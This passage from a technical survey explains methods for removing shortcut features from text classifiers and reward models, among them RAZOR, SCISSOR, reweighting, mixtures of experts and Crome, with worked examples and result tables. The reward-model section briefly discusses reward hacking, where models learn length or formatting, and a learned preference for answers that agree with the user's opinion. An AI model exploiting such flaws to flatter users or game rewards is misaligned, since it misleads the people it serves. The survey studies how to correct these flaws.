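The formula for g(d) uses a word's rarity and position but not its identity. In the 200 film reviews, "horror" and "romantic" each occur in 100 reviews. "This horror film is dull" and "This romantic film is dull" therefore get the same list of numbers, and the score can't reflect the genre shortcut. "Not" is easier to detect because it adds a word to one group of claims, often in a similar place, and the other group may have nothing comparable there. The language model might still remove "horror" when it rewrites a review, but only by chance.

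The score also doesn't distinguish a shortcut like "horror" from genuine evidence like "dreadful", so evening out these statistics could weaken the genuine evidence. If the rewriting replaces "dreadful" with other complaints in 40 of the 80 negative reviews that contain it, the word remains in 40 negative and 20 positive reviews. Its negative share falls from 80% to 67%, and its z-statistic from 6 to 2.6. The reviews still contain complaints, because the labels must stay correct, but this word is less useful to a classifier.

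This seems to have done little harm on FEVER, since accuracy on the ordinary test rose slightly. A FEVER classifier should compare the claim with the evidence, and it can do that without the word "not". The risk is greater where the wording itself decides the label, as when classifying writing as formal or informal.

Yang and colleagues tested whether their score was a useful guide for rewriting by replacing it with a comparison of the network's own representations. The classifiers then did worse on FEVER. Yang and colleagues didn't compare using the score with rewriting randomly chosen texts, which would show more directly how much the score contributes.

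### Breaking up clusters of meaning

The same three researchers, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), later turned to conceptual shortcuts in *SCISSOR*. Their method tries to prevent mistakes like the one about the "Thai steak" by changing a network's representations rather than the texts. It first groups the training texts with Markov clustering, which turns the similarities between texts into probabilities of stepping from one text to another, then simulates many random steps. The clustering repeatedly strengthens the likely steps and weakens the unlikely ones until the texts split into separate clusters.

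A cluster counts as a potential shortcut if one label dominates it. The paper describes this step without a numerical cut-off or any check on what the texts have in common. A cluster of mostly positive romance reviews would count, but so would a cluster of complaints about rude waiters, which is mostly negative because rude service is a legitimate reason for a bad review.

For each text in such a cluster, called the anchor, the program picks three others at random. If the anchor praises a romantic film, they could be:

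- praise for a horror film, which has the same label but belongs to another cluster;
- praise for another romantic film, which has the same label and belongs to the same cluster;
- a complaint, which has the other label.

A small network added to the end of the pretrained one learns from comparisons between these texts. In each comparison, one text should be closer to the anchor than another. The loss has the same form as SALAD's contrastive loss, with a margin of 0.2. Most of the comparisons separate praise from complaints, but one requires praise for the horror film to be closer to the anchor than praise for the other romantic film. If the horror review is 0.5 from the anchor and the romantic one is 0.1, the loss is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, and it is zero only when the horror review is nearer by at least 0.2. Sharing a genre then no longer brings two reviews together. Since the other comparisons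 still keep the labels apart, a genuine complaint about waiters shouldn't lose all its influence, even if the program breaks up its cluster.

The program alternates between clustering and training, because texts that leave one cluster can form another. It stops when the Hopkins statistic, a measure of clumping, settles near 0.5, which indicates that the texts no longer form clusters. A simple classifier then learns the labels from the new representations.

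Yang and colleagues tested six models on four benchmarks. BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 3.2 classified Yelp reviews by sentiment and sentences from GYAFC, a collection of online answers, by formality. Three image networks (ViT, Swin and DINOv2) classified chest X-rays by whether they showed pneumonia and Not-MNIST images by letter. They trained the models on examples from clusters dominated by one label and tested them on examples from balanced clusters. Average F1 across the three models for each benchmark rose by 5.3 points on GYAFC, 7.3 on Yelp, 7.7 on the X-rays and 1 on Not-MNIST.

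The table gives accuracy on the text benchmarks. The third column is for an ordinary contrastive loss that separates the labels without considering clusters.

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | Contrastive loss, labels only | SCISSOR | RAZOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, GYAFC | 70.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 72.8% |
| BERT, Yelp | 81.2% | 88.6% | 90.7% | 82.2% |
| RoBERTa, GYAFC | 73.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 73.6% |
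| RoBERTa, Yelp | 75.8% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.2, GYAFC | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.2, Yelp | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% | 94.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the contrastive loss rather than from breaking up clusters. Without clustering, the loss achieves nearly all of the improvement for RoBERTa and 7.4 of the 9.5 points for BERT on Yelp. Llama 3.2, initially the strongest of the three models, gains almost nothing. Yang and colleagues attribute this to representations clumping less in larger models.

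It's also unclear what the clusters contain. The researchers compared them with topics from a standard topic model, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. They report a clear positive link, but their values run up to 2.44, which is possible only if they multiplied the index by 100, as they did with some other measures. If so, the best agreement was 0.024, barely above chance. Texts in the same cluster did share more words than texts in different clusters, so the clusters may partly reflect wording.

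The test set comes from the same clustering as the training set, so the results show that the method helps when these clusters stop predicting the label. They don't show whether it would remove a known shortcut such as "food means praise". There is also little reason to expect it to catch a phrase like "3 out of 10", which can occur in reviews of any genre and so may not form a cluster.

RAZOR's results in the last column bear on the worry about genuine evidence. It lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy on formality by 2.4 points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to these collections having few superficial shortcuts to remove. Rewriting could have blurred the wording that makes a sentence formal, or introduced wrong labels. But RAZOR raised BERT's accuracy on the same task by 2.4 points, so the evidence of damage is limited to one model.

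### Letting a weak classifier find the exceptions

Reweighting normally requires a known shortcut, because it gives more weight to training examples where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Around 2020, researchers including Utama and colleagues used a weak classifier instead of a known shortcut. They assumed that shortcuts are easier to learn than genuine evidence, so a classifier with little training data would learn mostly shortcuts. Others weakened the classifier by making it smaller, stopping its training early or using only its first layers.

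Suppose a weak classifier learns the genre rule from the 200 film reviews. The rule fails on the 20 positive horror reviews and the 20 negative romantic ones. If each of these 40 reviews counts four times in the main training, the positive horror reviews have a total weight of 80, the same as the 80 negative ones. "Ghost" also balances, with a weight of 48 on each side, though nobody named "horror" or "ghost" as a shortcut.

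The same arithmetic removes genuine evidence if the weak classifier learns that evidence first. If it relies on "dreadful", which has the same counts as "horror", its exceptions include the 20 positive reviews that contain the word. Counting these four times gives "dreadful" a total weight of 80 in both the positive and the negative reviews, so the word no longer gives the main classifier evidence of a complaint. Mislabelled reviews are also likely to be exceptions, so they would count four times too.

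### Tuning without a test for the shortcut

Reweighting by a weak classifier needs no list during training, but someone must still choose settings such as how much extra weight the exceptions get. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, point out that earlier researchers chose them with tests built around known shortcuts. Accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide here, since removing a shortcut often lowers it. Honda and colleagues distinguish three settings:

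- With a *known* shortcut, the developer can use its details in training.
- With an *unknown* shortcut, training proceeds without those details, but the developer tunes the method on data where the shortcut fails.
- With a *fully unknown* shortcut, the developer has only ordinary data for both training and tuning.

Many methods that seem to need no knowledge of the shortcut therefore belong to the middle group. Their published results show how well they work when the developer already has a challenge set for the right shortcut.

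Honda and colleagues' own method is for the fully unknown case. They give BERT several final layers, called *experts*, and a *router* that decides how much each expert counts for a given text. With p_k(y | x) as expert k's probability for label y and π_k(x) as its weight, the prediction is

p(y | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) · p_k(y | x).

An extra penalty trains the router to send different texts to different experts, so that one expert might learn to use genre, for example, and another the opinions. The developer picks the number of experts and the penalty strength that give the lowest combined loss on ordinary data.

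The router's weights reflect the training data, so they can be wrong when the data change. Honda and colleagues therefore discard the weights at test time and combine the experts' predictions in one of two ways. The first is a plain average. The second is pessimistic. It takes the lowest probability any expert gives each label, then chooses the label for which this minimum is highest.

Suppose three experts classify a favourable review of a horror film. The one that relies on genre gives "positive" a probability of 0.2, the one that relies on opinions gives it 0.97, and the third gives it 0.6. If the router weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the combined probability is 0.32, and the review is wrongly labelled negative. A plain average gives 0.59, so the label is correctly "positive". The pessimistic rule compares the lowest probability that any expert gives each label, which is 0.2 for "positive"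 and 0.03 for "negative", so it also chooses "positive".

With two labels, the pessimistic rule always chooses the label favored by the expert whose probability is furthest from 50%. It worked here because the opinion expert was the most confident. If the genre expert had given "positive" a probability of 1%, the rule would have chosen "negative".

Honda and colleagues reran earlier methods without tuning them on the challenge sets. They kept most of the published settings, so this probably didn't disadvantage those methods much. The table shows accuracy for some of them. QQP is a collection of question pairs in which the classifier must identify paraphrases, and FEVER Symmetric is a challenge set for the shortcuts in FEVER's claims. JTT gives extra weight to examples that a weak classifier got wrong. Self-debiasing, Utama and colleagues' method, also uses a teacher model to moderate the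 weights.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.4% | 55.2% | 91.5% | 36.7% | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Self-debiasing | 84.5% | 63.7% | 90.5% | 31.0% | 87.1% | 59.7% |
| JTT | 80.7% | 57.3% | 89.4% | 36.0% | 82.7% | 53.0% |
| Experts, router's weights | 84.4% | 59.4% | 91.4% | 34.9% | 87.0% | 58.9% |
| Experts, plain average | 83.0% | 63.6% | 89.1% | 47.0% | 87.6% | 62.2% |
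| Experts, pessimistic rule | 81.0% | 67.2% | 83.8% | 55.7% | 85.3% | 61.8% |

All seven earlier methods that Honda and colleagues reran scored below ordinary BERT on PAWS. The pessimistic rule scored 19 points above BERT there, but lost almost eight points on ordinary QQP data. A developer could reduce this loss by using the rule only when the data seem to have changed. The router's penalty may help detect such a change, since it can be computed without labels and rose from 0.02 on ordinary MNLI data to 0.63 on HANS. On FEVER, however, it moved only slightly, and in the opposite direction.

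FEVER is also where the method helped least, probably because its shortcuts are short phrases. The router sent most texts containing "did not", "does not" or "to be" to the same expert. Honda and colleagues suggest that BERT's final layer, which all the experts share as input, is too abstract to separate such local patterns. This limits the method's use against lexical shortcuts. Switching to DeBERTa-v3-large, a bigger and stronger network, doesn't by itself solve the problem on HANS, where it scored 66.3% with the router's weights and 74.4% with the pessimistic rule.

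### Naming what makes an answer good

The same difficulty arises with reward models, which learn from pairs of answers where people preferred one. They can pick up accidental features of the preferred answers, such as length or formatting. Some remedies target features that the developer names. For example, *Beyond Reward Hacking* penalises the influence of a chosen concept, and other researchers rewrite answers to measure the effect of a given attribute.

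*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that has a language model name the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, rather than the shortcuts. Crome then generates two kinds of training pair.

In the first kind, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one aspect of its quality, for example by inserting a factual error, while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The rewrite resembles a label-flipping edit.

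The second kind teaches indifference. The program takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the correct result is a tie. If one answer about baking is twice as long as another, and the question is now about tax law, the extra length shouldn't earn it a higher score. With Δ as the difference between the two scores and σ as the function that turns it into a probability of preference, the loss for a tied pair is

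L_tie = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The tied pairs are necessary because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. For example, a clearer explanation is often longer, so pairs in which one answer is preferred could teach the reward model to favour length.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, for models that are built on Gemma 2 9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs.

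| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome had the highest average in all six combinations of three base models and two types of reward model, though RRM did better on difficult chat in three of them. Another test used changes that shouldn't affect an answer's merit, such as paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant code. Crome's Gemma 2 9B model was more accurate than its rivals on 21 of 23 such changes, even though none of its training pairs targeted them. The changes still reduced its accuracy by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM.

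Part of the advantage could come from information about good answers encoded in Gemini. When Srivastava and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, a weaker model, to name the attributes and write the answers, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. The tied pairs also help, as every version of the method with them outperformed one without them.

A theoretical result in the paper explains why the method might not need a list. In a simplified model, the error in estimating the value of the good attributes grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes, so even a very large number of them adds little error. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a good attribute never changes an irrelevant one. The example of clarity and length violates the second assumption.

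Training on tied pairs can't remove every unwanted preference. For example, a reward model may favour answers that agree with the user's opinion. When the program substitutes an unrelated question, that opinion is gone and neither answer can agree with it, so the tie doesn't weaken the preference. The method also ignores good qualities that don't depend on the question. It treats a harmless answer and a dangerous one as equal when both are irrelevant, though the harmless one is arguably better. The higher safety scores suggest that this did no serious damage, perhaps because the model learns the difference from the first kind of pair.

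### What takes the place of the list

The last column of the table follows from how each method works and isn't a measured result.

| Method | Assumption in place of a list | Shortcut it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| RAZOR | Shortcuts change the pattern of common and rare words, and a language model can rewrite a text without changing its label. | Words that are equally common and occur in the same positions, such as "horror" and "romantic" |
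| SCISSOR | Texts that share a shortcut form a cluster in which one label dominates. | A phrase scattered across many clusters, such as "3 out of 10" |
| Reweighting by a weak classifier | A weak classifier learns shortcuts before genuine evidence. | A subtle shortcut that only the main classifier learns |
| Mixture of experts | Experts learn different features, and those that use genuine evidence can outweigh the rest. | A shortcut that all the experts use |
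| Crome | A language model can name what makes an answer good and change it without changing much else. | A preference that depends on the question, such as agreement with the user's opinion |
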